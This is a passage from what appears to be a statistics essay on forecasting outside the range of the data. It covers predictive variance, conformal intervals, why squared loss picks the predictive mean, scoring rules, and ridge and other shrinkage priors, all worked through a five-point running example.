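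They then fitted a sum of sine and cosine waves with more coefficients than cases, using a prior that favours small coefficients. The model includes the flat line and the prior favours it, but the posterior put most of its weight on wiggly curves that followed the noise. The predictive variance was small near the observed inputs and large elsewhere, although each curve in the model has the same noise variance at all inputs.

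Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying by the prior. With η = 0.25, each observation counts as a quarter of an observation, so the prior has more influence. In the simulation, this removed the overfitting and made the predictive variance nearly constant. De Heide and colleagues also report two real data sets on which standard Bayesian methods of this kind did badly and a suitable learning rate gave much better results.

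A line with two coefficients has far less room to overfit. With a flat prior and σ² fixed at 0.633, a learning rate of 0.25 would multiply the leverage by four, which would raise the predictive variance at x = 10 from 3.86 to 13.5 and leave the forecast unchanged. The larger variance is still only about half the expected squared error under the bend.

### How often intervals fail outside the data

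A prediction interval's coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it, and researchers can measure it by holding back part of a data set. *Engression* (2023) proposes a new method for modelling whole distributions and compares its 95% intervals on three real data sets with the usual intervals from linear regression and those from two methods that estimate the upper and lower limits directly. Most of the methods covered about 95% of the training data. Outside the range of the training inputs, coverage stayed good for the new method but fell well below 95% for the other three.

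One of the data sets relates global mean temperature to radiation. The relationship is curved within the training range and straight beyond it, so a line fitted to the training data has the wrong slope outside that range.

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, separated the effect of extrapolation from other causes of failure. They predicted the dry mass of a tree's foliage from its crown area, and the age of abalone from measurements of the animals. They split each data set into eight parts, once at random and once by size. In the split by size, the part held back covered a range of sizes missing from the training data. Intervals designed to cover 80% of outcomes did so on the random parts but covered less than 80% on some of the parts split by size.

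Pfister and Bühlmann's own intervals avoided the shortfall by assuming that the relation's derivatives are no more extreme outside the range of the data than inside it, but this made the intervals somewhat too wide. They acknowledge that the assumption cannot be checked with data from inside the range.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction does not need a correct model, so it may help when the variance formula understates the error. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes it as a way to add a measure of uncertainty to an existing prediction model, and credits Vladimir Vovk and collaborators with pioneering it in the 1990s.

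In the simplest version, a forecaster fits the line to some of the cases and records the size of its errors on the others. If there are 19 held-out cases and the new case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The chance that it is the largest is one in 20, so the forecast plus or minus the largest held-out error contains the new outcome at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the line is a poor model.

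The guarantee holds on average over new cases from the same source. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that it doesn't apply to any particular input and puts no limit on errors outside the range of the held-out data. For a very large sample with inputs from 1 to 5 and the bend described above, the conformal interval would be about ±1.6 everywhere. It would cover 95% of new outcomes at inputs from 1 to 5 but practically none at x = 10, where the truth is 4.7 below the forecast.

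Coverage can also be wrong at particular inputs within the range of the data. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) calculates the coverage at each input when a line is fitted to a sine curve or to a linear relation with uneven noise. In these cases, coverage at some inputs can stay far from the target however much data there is.

Other ways of checking intervals against held-out errors have the same limit. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) shows that the usual regression interval loses its stated coverage when the model is wrong, and that adjusting its width to match observed errors restores the coverage for future cases from the same population. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) shows that leaving out one case at a time gives a good estimate of the usual interval's true coverage in large samples, also without assuming that the true relationship is linear.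 In the running example, each of the five outcomes lies inside the 95% interval calculated from the other four. This gives some support for using the interval for new cases between 1 and 5, but not at x = 10.

Reweighting the held-out cases to resemble the new ones can help if the two groups overlap. *Engression* notes that the necessary weights become infinite where the density of the training data falls to zero.

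Fadnavis's leverage-weighted method corrects only for differences in leverage. It divides each held-out error by √(1 + h), ranks the scaled errors, and multiplies the chosen quantile by √(1 + h*) at the new input. Fadnavis proves that the average coverage guarantee holds for any weighting by leverage.

The standard simulation had 30 inputs, 300 training cases, 500 held-out cases and a coverage target of 90%. The gap in coverage between low-leverage and high-leverage cases grew when the model had almost as many coefficients as training cases. With 270 inputs and 300 training cases, the gap was 12.4 percentage points for intervals of equal width and 3.3 for weighted intervals. Weighting reduced the gap much less when the noise depended on the inputs in a way that leverage did not capture (from 2.1 points to 2.0) and on real diabetes data (from 6.1 to 5.6).

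Weighting by leverage accounts for uncertainty about the line's coefficients, but not for the error from fitting a straight line to a relationship that bends. In the very large sample, leverage is close to zero even at x = 10, so the weighted interval there would still be about ±1.6.

### Leverage as a warning about shape

Leverage is still a useful sign that a forecast depends on the assumed shape, as long as the forecaster compares it with the leverages of the observed cases. With ten cases at each input, the leverage at x = 10 is only 0.51, but that is 8.5 times the largest leverage in the data, 0.06. The ratio was the same with five cases in total, because repeating the same inputs brings the data no closer to x = 10.

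*On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data* (Conn, Johnson and Boveng, 2015) uses a rule of this kind, based on work by Dennis Cook. A forecast counts as an extrapolation if its leverage exceeds the largest leverage among the observed cases. For the five points that limit is 0.6, so the rule flags every input below 1 or above 5. For models where leverage has no simple formula, Conn and colleagues compare the variances of the predicted means instead.

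They tested the rule by simulating animal populations on 100 landscapes of 900 cells each, with surveys of 45 cells. Each model they fitted deliberately left out one of the three habitat variables that determined where the animals lived. In one simulated survey that favoured cells near a central base, the estimate of total abundance was 57% too high when they counted every cell and 16% too high when they counted only the cells within the limit. Across the simulations, counting only those cells reduced bias substantially, especially for surveys that covered the landscape unevenly.

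The rule also flagged implausible predictions from models of real ribbon seal counts in the Bering Sea. Two of Conn and colleagues' three models predicted far too many seals along the southern edge of the study area to be believable, and most of those predictions were beyond the limit. A forecast within the limit can still be badly wrong, as with the remaining 16% error in the simulated survey, because leverage doesn't account for variables that the model leaves out.

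## Why squared loss ignores the variance

If the forecaster accepts the straight line and the flat prior, then given the five points, the outcome y at x = 10 has a mean of 10.3 and a variance of 3.86. The forecaster must choose a single number, a, with loss (y − a)². The best a minimizes the expected loss, and a few lines of algebra show that it doesn't depend on the variance.

### Splitting the expected loss

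Let m be the mean of the predictive distribution and V its variance. The error of the forecast is

y − a = (y − m) + (m − a),

and its square is

(y − a)² = (y − m)² + 2(m − a)(y − m) + (m − a)².

Now average over the predictive distribution. The first term averages V, by the definition of variance. In the middle term, m − a is a fixed number and y − m averages zero, so the whole term drops out. The last term contains nothing random. Therefore

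expected squared loss = V + (m − a)².

The forecaster controls only (m − a)², which is zero at a = m and positive everywhere else. The rest of the expected loss, V, is the same for every a. The proof doesn't assume a normal distribution or a linear model. Carnegie Mellon's *Predicting Quantitative Features* (2008) reaches the same answer by setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero.

| distance of a from the mean | added loss | expected loss at x = 3 | expected loss at x = 10 |
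|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 3.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.76 | 4.86 |
| 3.3 | 10.89 | 11.65 | 14.75 |
| 6.3 | 39.69 | 40.45 | 43.55 |

Lowering the forecast at x = 10 from 10.3 to 7 adds 10.9 to an expected loss of 3.9. Lowering it to 4.0, the average outcome, adds 39.7. Changing the forecast by the same amount at x = 3, where it is far more reliable, adds just as much.

More data would reduce the part of V that comes from uncertainty about the line, but changing the forecast a would not. Allowing for uncertainty about σ² as well raises V to 11.6, but moving a to 7 still adds 10.89 to the expected loss.

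With four cases instead of five, the estimate of σ² would have only two degrees of freedom, so V and the expected squared loss of every forecast would be infinite. The mean would still be the best forecast in a useful sense. Gneiting points out that adding a term that depends only on y to a loss does not change the best forecast. Subtracting y² from the squared loss leaves a² − 2ay, whose average, a² − 2am, is finite and smallest at a = m.

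The argument applies to each input separately, so the best forecasting rule gives the predictive mean at every x, even if V changes with x. The variance also has no effect on the best forecast when the same number must be used for several inputs. If x = 3 and x = 10 are equally likely, the best single forecast is 7.15, halfway between their predictive means of 4.0 and 10.3, although the outcome at x = 10 has five times the variance.

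The bias–variance trade-off is consistent with this. Forecasters can sometimes lower their total error by accepting some bias in return for a less variable estimate. In an example from Carnegie Mellon's notes, the true relation is a constant plus a rapid oscillation of height 0.01. A fitted constant had a typical error of 0.50 on new data, compared with 0.51 for a fitted curve of the correct form. The trade-off averages over all the data sets that one true relation could produce. In the running example, forecasting the average outcome at x = 10 beats least squares on that average if the true slope is between −0.25 and 0.25. But the forecaster has one data set and doesn't know the slope. Given the five points and the flat prior, the probability of a slope in that range is about one in 200, and the predictive mean already takes it into account.

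### Which losses need only the mean

Multiplied out, squared loss is a² − 2ay + y². The choice and the outcome interact only in −2ay, where y appears to the first power. More generally, suppose that the loss from choosing a when the outcome is y has the form

L(a, y) = A(a) + B(a)·y + C(y),

where A and B are any functions of the choice and C is any function of the outcome. The expected loss is A(a) + B(a)·m plus the average of C(y). That average is the same for every a, so the best choice depends on the predictive distribution only through m. For squared loss C(y) is y², which averages V + m², and this is the only place where the variance enters.

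The variance can also be irrelevant to choices other than forecasts. Suppose a factory manager must set production, a, before knowing demand, y, which has a mean of 10.3. Missing demand costs (y − a)², and changing production from its current level of 6 costs (a − 6)². The total has the required form, and the best a is 8.15, halfway between 6 and 10.3, whatever the variance of demand. It would also be 8.15 if the manager knew that demand would be 10.3. The manager produces less than the expected demand because changing production is costly, not because demand is uncertain.

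If the difference in loss between two choices is not a straight-line function of y, as with absolute error, its average can differ between two distributions with the same mean, so the comparison depends on more than the mean. We also need the choice a not to affect the variance of y, because otherwise the average of C(y) would depend on a.

In the factory example the mean determines the best choice but isn't equal to it. The losses for which the mean itself is the best forecast form a smaller family. Take a convex function φ, which is a curve that bends upwards, and draw its tangent at a. Let the loss be the height of the curve above this tangent at y:

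φ(y) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(y − a).

This is a Bregman loss. It has the linear form above, with B(a) = −φ′(a). Subtracting the expected loss at m from the expected loss at a leaves

φ(m) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(m − a),

the height of the curve above the same tangent at m. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so no forecast does better than the mean. With φ(y) = y² this height is (m − a)², as in the decomposition.

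Savage (1971) showed the converse. Gneiting explains that, under mild smoothness conditions, any loss for which the mean is always a best forecast must be a Bregman loss. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) still relies on this characterisation. Savage also showed that squared loss and its constant multiples are the only Bregman losses that depend just on the error, y − a.

Other Bregman losses penalize errors of the same size differently at different levels. For a positive outcome y and a positive forecast a, the QLIKE loss is y/a − log(y/a) − 1, where log is the natural logarithm. If the outcome has mean 10.3, a forecast of 7 adds 0.085 to the expected loss, while a forecast of 13.6, which is just as far from the mean, adds only 0.035. Despite this asymmetry, the best forecast is still 10.3, however wide the distribution is.

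### Certainty equivalence

Economists found the same condition in decisions made over time, and they call the result certainty equivalence. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* credit the term to Herbert Simon (1956) and a similar earlier result to Henri Theil (1954).

Simon was working on a US Navy contract at Carnegie's business school. According to Klein's history of the group, the team studied a paint factory that regularly made about 1,500 items, most of them with strongly seasonal sales. They wanted rules for production, inventories and employment that a firm could compute with the limited means of the 1950s. They modeled costs as quadratic partly because that made the calculations much easier.

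Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, considers a planner who acts over several periods and can use new information along the way. Under certain conditions, the best first-period action is the same as if every uncertain quantity were sure to equal its mean. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, describe a standard set of conditions in which costs are quadratic, the quantities involved follow linear equations over time, and the random shocks are normal. The planner can then solve the problem as if the future were known, and afterwards replace the unknown values with their best forecasts.

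QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* checks this on a small example. In each period a quantity y changes to 0.9y + u + noise, where u is the planner's action. The planner's loss each period is y² + u², and future losses are discounted by 5% per period. The best action is about −0.52 times the current y for any noise standard deviation from 0 to 3, but the expected total loss rises by about 28 for each unit of noise variance. Hansen and Sargent observe that such a planner prefers less uncertainty but does not act differently because of it.

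This holds only if the planner trusts the model. Hansen and Sargent also analyse a planner who suspects that the equations are somewhat wrong and wants a rule that still performs tolerably under the most damaging errors. This planner can also begin by solving the problem as if the future were known, but the forecasts that go into the solution come from a deliberately distorted model, so the amount of noise affects the planner's actions.

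### The case for hedging

A forecaster may accept the algebra and still feel uneasy about 10.3. Errors will be larger at x = 10 than at x = 3, so moving towards a safer number seems prudent.

Let e = y − 10.3 be the error of the original forecast. Lowering the forecast to 7 changes the loss by

(e + 3.3)² − e² = 6.6e + 10.89.

If the outcome is 8.3, then e = −2 and the lower forecast's squared loss is 2.31 lower. If the outcome is 12.3, then e = 2 and its squared loss is 24.09 higher. These two outcomes are equally likely, so the lower forecast increases the squared loss by an average of 10.89 across them. A larger variance makes 6.6e vary more widely, but its average remains zero.

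The variance does affect how often the hedge turns out better. The forecast of 7 is closer than 10.3 to any outcome below 8.65, which has a probability of about 20%. At x = 3, lowering the forecast by the same 3.3 would turn out better only about 3% of the time. Hedging at high leverage therefore succeeds more often, but it raises the expected squared loss by the same amount.

Lowering the forecast by 3.3 adds 10.89 to the expected squared loss whenever the error averages zero, even if errors on the two sides aren't equally likely. For example, the error could be −1 nine times out of ten and +9 otherwise.

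A reason to expect an error in a particular direction would justify moving the forecast. Carnegie Mellon University's slides include a proof that the errors of the best linear predictor average zero and are uncorrelated with the input, even if the true relation is not linear. So within the population that the data come from, a forecaster can't improve on that predictor by flattening its line. The proof doesn't cover an input far outside that population, such as x = 10. If the true relation has the downward bend described earlier, the least-squares forecast there is 4.7 too high on average, and a forecaster who knew this should lower it to 5.6.

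Suppose the forecaster suspects a bend and, after seeing the data, thinks upward and downward bends are equally likely. The two shifts cancel in the mean, so the forecast stays at 10.3, while the variance rises by 4.7², from 3.86 to 25.95. The five points actually fit the downward bend slightly better. If these two bends were the only possibilities and were equally probable before the data, the downward one would now have a probability of about 58%, and the best forecast would be about 9.6. The forecast moves because one direction has become more probable than the other, not because the distribution is wider.

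### What one number leaves out

Two inputs can have the same forecast and very different expected errors. Removing the slope from the running example while keeping the five residuals gives outcomes of 3.8, 3.9, 5.0, 3.1 and 4.2. The least-squares line is now flat, so the forecast is 4.0 at both x = 3 and x = 10. The estimated noise variance is still 0.633, and the expected squared error is 0.76 at x = 3 and 3.86 at x = 10. Someone who receives only the two forecasts can't tell which is more reliable.

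Under squared loss, the forecaster gains nothing by reporting the predictive variances. A forecaster who treats the fitted line as the truth, and so reports a variance of 0.633 everywhere, gets the same loss as one who reports the predictive variances, because both forecast 4.0. Gneiting shows that any loss for which the mean is the best forecast can also score a whole distribution when applied to the distribution's mean. Forecasters can't expect to improve this score by reporting a distribution they don't believe in, but they also lose nothing by reporting the wrong variance, because every distribution with the same mean gets the same score.

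Using the wrong variance can do harm. If σ² is 0.633, a 95% interval that ignores uncertainty about the line is 4.0 ± 1.6 at both inputs. It contains the outcome about 93% of the time at x = 3 but only about 57% of the time at x = 10. Kuboki warns that treating estimated parameters as known can seriously understate the spread of outcomes.

### Scoring the whole distribution

The logarithmic score measures what squared loss omits. It is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster assigned to the outcome that occurred, so lower scores are better. For a normal distribution with centre a and variance v, the score is

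½ log(2πv) + (y − a)²/(2v).

Stating a small v makes every miss expensive, while stating a large v raises the score even when the forecast is accurate. By the decomposition, the average score over the predictive distribution is

½ log(2πv) + [V + (m − a)²]/(2v).

The best centre is m for every v, and with a = m the best variance is V. The point forecast is therefore the same as under squared loss, but the forecaster now has a reason to get the variance right. Moving the centre away from m still worsens the expected score, though by less where the variance is large. With the correct variance stated, a move of 3.3 adds 7.2 to the expected score at x = 3 and 1.4 at x = 10.

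When the centre is m, this score is half the QLIKE loss of the forecast v for the outcome (y − m)², plus a term in y alone. A Bregman loss suits variance forecasts because a variance is itself a mean, the mean of the squared error. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* notes that researchers in financial econometrics regularly use QLIKE to evaluate variance forecasts.

If the forecaster believes the model and the prior, the posterior predictive distribution has the lowest expected score of any distribution, normal or not. Any other distribution's expected score is higher by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the predictive one, which is never negative. George, Liang and Xu (2006), in *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback-Leibler loss*, credit this result to Aitchison (1975). They also credit Aitchison with a comparison that doesn't require believing the prior.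 For normal data with a known variance, the flat-prior predictive distribution has a lower average score than the distribution with the estimated mean plugged in, whatever the true mean.

George and Xu (2008), in *Predictive Density Estimation for Multiple Regression*, extend the comparison to regression. For a single new input, the derivation is short. Fix the true coefficients and treat σ² as known. Someone who knew the true line would state a normal distribution with variance σ² and have an average score of ½ log(2πσ²) + ½. Now take a forecaster who centres the distribution on the least-squares forecast and states a variance v. Over repeated samples the average squared error is σ²(1 + h*), so the average score is ½ log(2πv) + σ²(1 + h*)/(2v). The cost of not knowing the line is the difference between the two scores:

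cost = ½ log(v/σ²) + σ²(1 + h*)/(2v) − ½.

A forecaster who ignores uncertainty about the coefficients states v = σ². The logarithm is then zero, and the expected excess log loss is (1 + h*)/2 − ½ = h*/2. A forecaster who includes that uncertainty states v = σ²(1 + h*). The last two terms then cancel, and the expected excess log loss is ½ log(1 + h*). This is smaller than h*/2 whenever h* is positive, because log(1 + h*) is then smaller than h*. Neither expression depends on the true coefficients, so the result holds for every true line.

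| x* | leverage | cost of ignoring the uncertainty | cost of including it | difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 2.55 | 0.90 | 1.65 |
| 20 | 29.1 | 14.55 | 1.70 | 12.85 |

The scores are logarithms of densities, so a difference in score corresponds to a ratio of densities. At x = 3, the forecaster who ignores the uncertainty typically assigns the actual outcome a density about 1% lower than the other forecaster does. At x = 10, that density is typically about a fifth of the other forecaster's.

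The difference is small wherever leverage is low, such as near the middle of a large data set. *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (2007) shows more generally that, in large samples, plugging in an estimate and averaging over a posterior have the same expected excess log loss to first order, p/(2n), where p is the number of parameters and n the number of cases. In regression, this equals h*/2 when h* is the average leverage of the observed cases, p/n. With ten cases at each of the inputs 1 to 5, the expected excess log loss at x = 10 would be 0.26 for plugging in and 0.21 for averaging.

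In regression, no single plug-in line can reproduce the posterior predictive distribution. Any such line gives predictions with the noise variance σ², and the posterior predictive variance is larger. George and Xu (2010), in *Bayesian Predictive Density Estimation*, note more generally that a posterior predictive distribution need not match the distribution under any single parameter value.

These penalties apply when the true relation is straight. With the downward bend, the average penalty at x = 10 is 20.0 for the forecaster who ignores uncertainty about the coefficients and 3.8 for the one who includes it. It would be only 1.9 for a forecaster who stated the full expected squared error, 25.95, as the variance. All three centre their distributions on the least-squares forecast, so they have the same expected squared loss, 25.95.

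## How prior beliefs let uncertainty change the forecast

The forecast of 10.3 at x = 10 comes from a flat prior, which makes a slope of 50 as likely beforehand as a slope of 0.5. But someone who has seen many similar relationships usually expects steep slopes to be rarer than shallow ones. With that prior, uncertainty about the slope changes the forecast because it changes the mean of the predictive distribution, which is still the best forecast under squared loss.

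### A prior on the slope

Suppose the forecaster's prior for the slope is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.1, so that slopes steeper than about 0.6 in either direction are unlikely. The prior for the height of the line at x = 3 stays flat, and σ² stays at 0.633. The five points alone put the slope at 0.9, with a variance of 0.063. When the prior and the estimation error are both normal, the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

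slope = (0/0.1 + 0.9/0.063) / (1/0.1 + 1/0.063) = 0.55.

The estimate gets 61% of the weight and the prior mean gets 39%. The line still passes through 4.0 at x = 3, but the forecast at x = 10 falls from 10.3 to 7.9.

How far the forecast falls depends on how uncertain the slope is. If ten cases at each input had produced the same fitted line, the slope's variance would be 0.0063, its posterior mean would be 0.85, and the forecast would be 9.9. The least-squares forecast is 10.3 for both data sets, which differ only in how reliable that forecast is.

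With a normal prior, the fraction of the distance that the forecast moves towards the prior's forecast equals the fraction of the slope's prior variance that remains after seeing the data. Here the posterior variance of the slope is 0.039, which is 39% of the prior variance, so the forecast moves 39% of the way from 10.3 to 4.0, the forecast from the prior alone.

Correcting the forecast again for uncertainty would therefore count that uncertainty twice. The predictive variance at x = 10 is still 2.66, and a forecaster uncomfortable with that might multiply the slope by 0.61 again and forecast 6.4. This would add 2.2 to the expected squared loss. A prior variance of 0.038 would give the same forecast, so the forecaster would be acting on a much narrower prior than the one they hold.

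A prior can also raise the forecast. If earlier studies of similar relationships had suggested slopes around 1.2, again with variance 0.1, the posterior mean would be 1.02 and the forecast would rise to 11.1. Uncertainty about the estimate moves the forecast towards what the forecaster previously believed, whether that is higher or lower.

### Ridge regression as a posterior mean

The same calculation with many coefficients is ridge regression. According to Hellton and Hjort (2017), in *Fridge*, Hoerl and Kennard introduced the method in 1970 for tables of inputs from which least squares can't produce a unique answer, and it has since become a standard prediction tool in genomics, where the inputs often far outnumber the cases. It chooses the coefficients β that minimize

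sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared coefficients.

The penalty λ sets how strongly the method favours small coefficients. Analysts usually subtract the averages from the inputs and outcomes and leave the intercept out of the penalty.

To derive this from Bayes' rule, give each coefficient an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ². The prior density is proportional to exp(−βᵀβ/2τ²), and the density of the data is proportional to exp(−sum of squared errors/2σ²). Their product is

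exp(−[sum of squared errors + (σ²/τ²)βᵀβ]/2σ²).

This is largest where the bracket is smallest, which is the ridge solution with λ = σ²/τ². The posterior is normal, so its most probable point is also its mean. The ridge coefficients are therefore the posterior mean under this prior, and in terms of the least-squares estimates they are

(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀXβ̂,

where I is the identity matrix. In the running example λ is 0.633/0.1 = 6.33 and XᵀX is the sum of squared input distances, 10, so the slope shrinks by the factor 10/16.33 = 0.61.

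With several inputs, the formula always separates into one-dimensional problems along some set of perpendicular directions. Let d² be the sum of squared distances of the cases from their average along one of these directions. In that direction, XᵀX multiplies the coefficient by d² and (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ divides it by d² + λ, so ridge regression shrinks the least-squares coefficient by the factor d²/(d² + λ). This factor is close to one in directions where the data vary a lot and close to zero where they hardly vary.

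For example, suppose two inputs tend to rise and fall together, each with a sum of squares of 10 and with a sum of products of 9. Then d² is 19 along the direction in which both rise and 1 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. With λ = 6.33, the factors are 0.75 and 0.14. Suppose also that there are two new points at the same distance from the average. The first is two units above average on both inputs, and the coefficients contribute 0.42 to its leverage. The second is two units above average on one input and two below on the other, and the coefficients contribute 8. Ridge regression pulls the forecast for the first point 25% of the way to the average outcome and the forecast for the second 86% of the way.

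The lecture notes *Ridge Regression and Shrinkage* add up these factors to get the model's effective degrees of freedom. In the example with two inputs, the sum is 0.89, so the ridge fit has less freedom to follow the data than an ordinary regression with a single slope.

### Distance alone does not increase the shrinkage

In a linear model with one input, the forecast shrinks toward the average outcome by the same proportion however far the new input lies from the data. The forecaster uses the slope's posterior mean, 0.55, at every x, so the forecast's distance from the average outcome is 61% of the least-squares distance whether x is 4, 10 or 100.

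The weights on the estimate and the prior do not change with distance from the average input, even though leverage rises, because both variances grow with the square of that distance. At a distance D, the error in the estimated slope contributes a variance of 0.063D² to the forecast. The prior variance of the line's height, relative to its height at x = 3, is 0.1D². The weights depend on the ratio of these variances, so D² cancels.

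A forecaster who wants forecasts to move towards the average as inputs get further from the data needs a different prior, one that does not assume a straight line. A Gaussian process is a prior over whole functions that gives the function's height at each input a normal distribution and specifies the correlation between the heights at any two inputs. Suppose every height has mean 4 and variance 2, and the heights at inputs D units apart have a correlation of 0.8 to the power D. Heights at nearby inputs then tend to be similar, while the heights at x = 5 and x = 10 have a correlation of only 0.33.

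Given the five outcomes and the same noise variance, the posterior mean of the height at x = 5 is 5.23, which is 1.23 above 4. Beyond the last data point, the expected departure from 4 is multiplied by 0.8 for each further unit of x. At x = 10 it is 1.23 × 0.8⁵ = 0.40, so the forecast is 4.4.

| x* | least squares | normal prior on the slope | its predictive variance | Gaussian process | its predictive variance |
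|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 0.92 | 5.2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 2.66 | 4.4 | 2.46 |
| 20 | 19.3 | 13.4 | 11.97 | 4.0 | 2.63 |
| 100 | 91.3 | 57.4 | 366 | 4.0 | 2.63 |

The two priors give almost the same forecast at x = 5. At x = 10 their forecasts differ by 3.5, although their predictive variances are still similar. Further out, the Gaussian process's predictive variance levels off at the prior variance plus the noise variance, while the straight line's keeps growing.

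The normal prior on the slope is also a Gaussian process, with a covariance of 0.1(x − 3)(x′ − 3) between the heights at x and x′, measured from the height at x = 3. Under that prior, the heights at 5 and 10 are perfectly correlated, so anything learned about one applies fully to the other. The forecast's return to 4.0 in the table therefore comes from the assumption that correlations fade with distance and depends little on the data. A forecaster could also model departures from a straight line instead of from 4, with correlations that fade in the same way, and the forecast would then return to that line far from the data.

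The five points are only weak evidence about which prior to use. With the central value fixed at 4 in both cases, the observed outcomes are about three times as probable under the straight-line prior as under the fading one, and the noise estimate of 0.633 already assumed a line. Someone who considered the two priors equally likely beforehand would now forecast 7.0 at x = 10.

### Shrinkage without a prior

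Some statisticians reject priors on coefficients but still shrink their estimates, because of a result that Charles Stein proved in 1956. Suppose someone estimates k separate quantities, and the estimates have independent normal errors with variance v. On average, the sum of the squared estimates exceeds the sum of the squared true values by kv, so the estimates as a group lie too far from zero. Multiplying all of them by a constant c gives a total expected squared error of

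c²kv + (1 − c)² × sum of squared true values.

Suppose k estimates, each with variance v, are all multiplied by a factor c. At c = 1 their total expected squared error is kv. Reducing c slightly always lowers this error, because the gain from less noise is proportional to the reduction, while the added error from bias is proportional to its square. The best c depends on the unknown true values, but it can be estimated from the data. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein showed that when k is at least three, the factor 1 − (k − 2)v/(sum of squared estimates) gives a lower total expected error than leaving the estimates alone, whatever the true values are. For ten estimates with variance 1 whose squares add up to 40, the factor is 0.8.

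This guarantee covers only the total error over all the quantities, so the estimate of any single one can get worse. It also doesn't apply to a single slope, such as the one in the running example.

John Copas applied similar reasoning to forecasts. *Fitted value shrinkage* (Ham and Rothman, 2023) describes his 1997 proposal to forecast with a weighted average of the least-squares forecast and the average outcome. To find the weight, he considered regressing new outcomes at the same inputs on the old fitted values. The slope would typically be below one, because the fitted values contain some of the noise in the old outcomes, which the new outcomes do not share. He estimated the weight on the average as 1/F, where F is the usual statistic for testing whether the inputs have any effect.

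For the five points, the fitted values have a sum of squares around their average of 8.1. Dividing by the noise variance of 0.633 gives F = 12.8, so the least-squares forecast gets a weight of 0.92, and the forecast at x = 10 is 9.8. A normal prior on the slope with mean 0 and variance 0.75 gives the same weight. Shrinkage estimated from the five points is therefore much milder than shrinkage under the prior variance of 0.1. The points fit that narrower prior somewhat poorly, because if it were right, a least-squares slope at least as far from zero as 0.9 would occur only about 3% of the time.

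Ham and Rothman develop Copas's idea into a general method and show that, with the best weight, it has a lower expected error than least squares at the observed inputs. They object to ridge regression because its forecasts depend on how the analyst codes the inputs. For instance, changing the reference category of a categorical input can change the ridge forecasts but not those of their method. In their experiments and data examples, the two methods predicted about equally well.

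Their method also treats leverage differently, because it pulls every forecast towards the average outcome by the same factor. For the two correlated inputs above, the high-leverage forecast would shrink no more than the low-leverage one. In Bayesian terms, this corresponds to a prior with covariance proportional to (XᵀX)⁻¹, under which the forecaster expects the largest coefficients in the directions where the data vary least. That is hard to justify in general, since the spread of the inputs in a sample usually gives no information about the size of the effects. Ridge regression instead uses the same prior variance in every direction, so its forecasts depend on the units of the inputs.

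### Tuning the shrinkage to the new input

Analysts usually choose the ridge penalty λ by cross-validation. They hold out parts of the data in turn, forecast them from the rest, and use the λ with the smallest average error for every new case. Hellton and Hjort argue that someone predicting the outcome for one patient should care about the error for that patient rather than the average, so they choose a separate λ for each new input. They call this method the focused ridge, or fridge.

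Hellton and Hjort start from the expected squared error of the ridge estimate of the height at x*, which is a squared bias plus a variance. With λ = 0 there is no bias, and the error is the least-squares value, σ²h*. As λ grows without limit, the forecast goes to zero, which is the average outcome when outcomes are centered, and the error approaches (x*ᵀβ)², the squared distance of the true height from zero. Hellton and Hjort show that at any new input, some positive λ has a lower error than λ = 0. The best λ depends on the true coefficients and noise variance, so they substitute estimates and correct for the overstatement of the squared bias that this causes.

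The formula for the best λ is simple when the data vary equally in all directions:

λ = σ² / (|β|² cos²α),

where |β| is the length of the vector of coefficients and α is the angle between that vector and the new input. The distance of the new input from the data has cancelled. The penalty is large when the new input is nearly perpendicular to the coefficients, which means that the true height is close to the average. It is small when the inputs have strong effects (one sentence in the paper says the reverse, but the formula is clear).

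With one input there is no angle to vary, so λ is σ²/β² at every x. Hellton and Hjort remark that the estimator has "lost its focus" in this case. For the five points, their corrected estimate gives λ = 0.85 and a shrinkage factor of 0.92, which is exactly Copas's factor, so the forecast at x = 10 is again 9.8.

With two or more inputs, the method can make a difference. In one of the paper's examples, the true coefficients are −1 and 1, and the cases form two clusters centred on the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The expected outcome is 0 in the first cluster and 2 in the second. Heavy shrinkage improves the forecasts in the first cluster but worsens them in the second, and cross-validation chooses a single amount of shrinkage that suits neither.

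Hellton and Hjort also tried the method on 25 kidney transplant patients, predicting each patient's weight gain over a year from the activity of 28,869 genes and the records of the other 24. The average squared error was 15.60, about 4% lower than the 16.24 for ridge regression with cross-validation, but the focused forecast was more accurate for only about 44% of the patients. With only 25 patients, this is weak evidence. Hellton and Hjort acknowledge that imprecise estimates of the coefficients can cancel the benefits of focusing.

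A Bayesian with a single prior would have no reason to vary λ across inputs, because the posterior mean of the coefficients is the same wherever one forecasts. The case for focusing therefore rests either on a non-Bayesian argument or on distrust of the single prior that ordinary ridge regression implies.

### When the new input is itself uncertain

Forecasters often have only a measurement of the new input, such as a patient's blood pressure reading, and the true value may differ. Whether the forecast should change to account for this depends on which inputs contain errors.

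Take first the case in which every input, old and new, has the same kind of measurement error. The errors spread the recorded inputs out sideways and make the fitted line flatter than the true relation. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, gives the factor by which the slope shrinks as

1 / (1 + (σₓ/σ_range)²),

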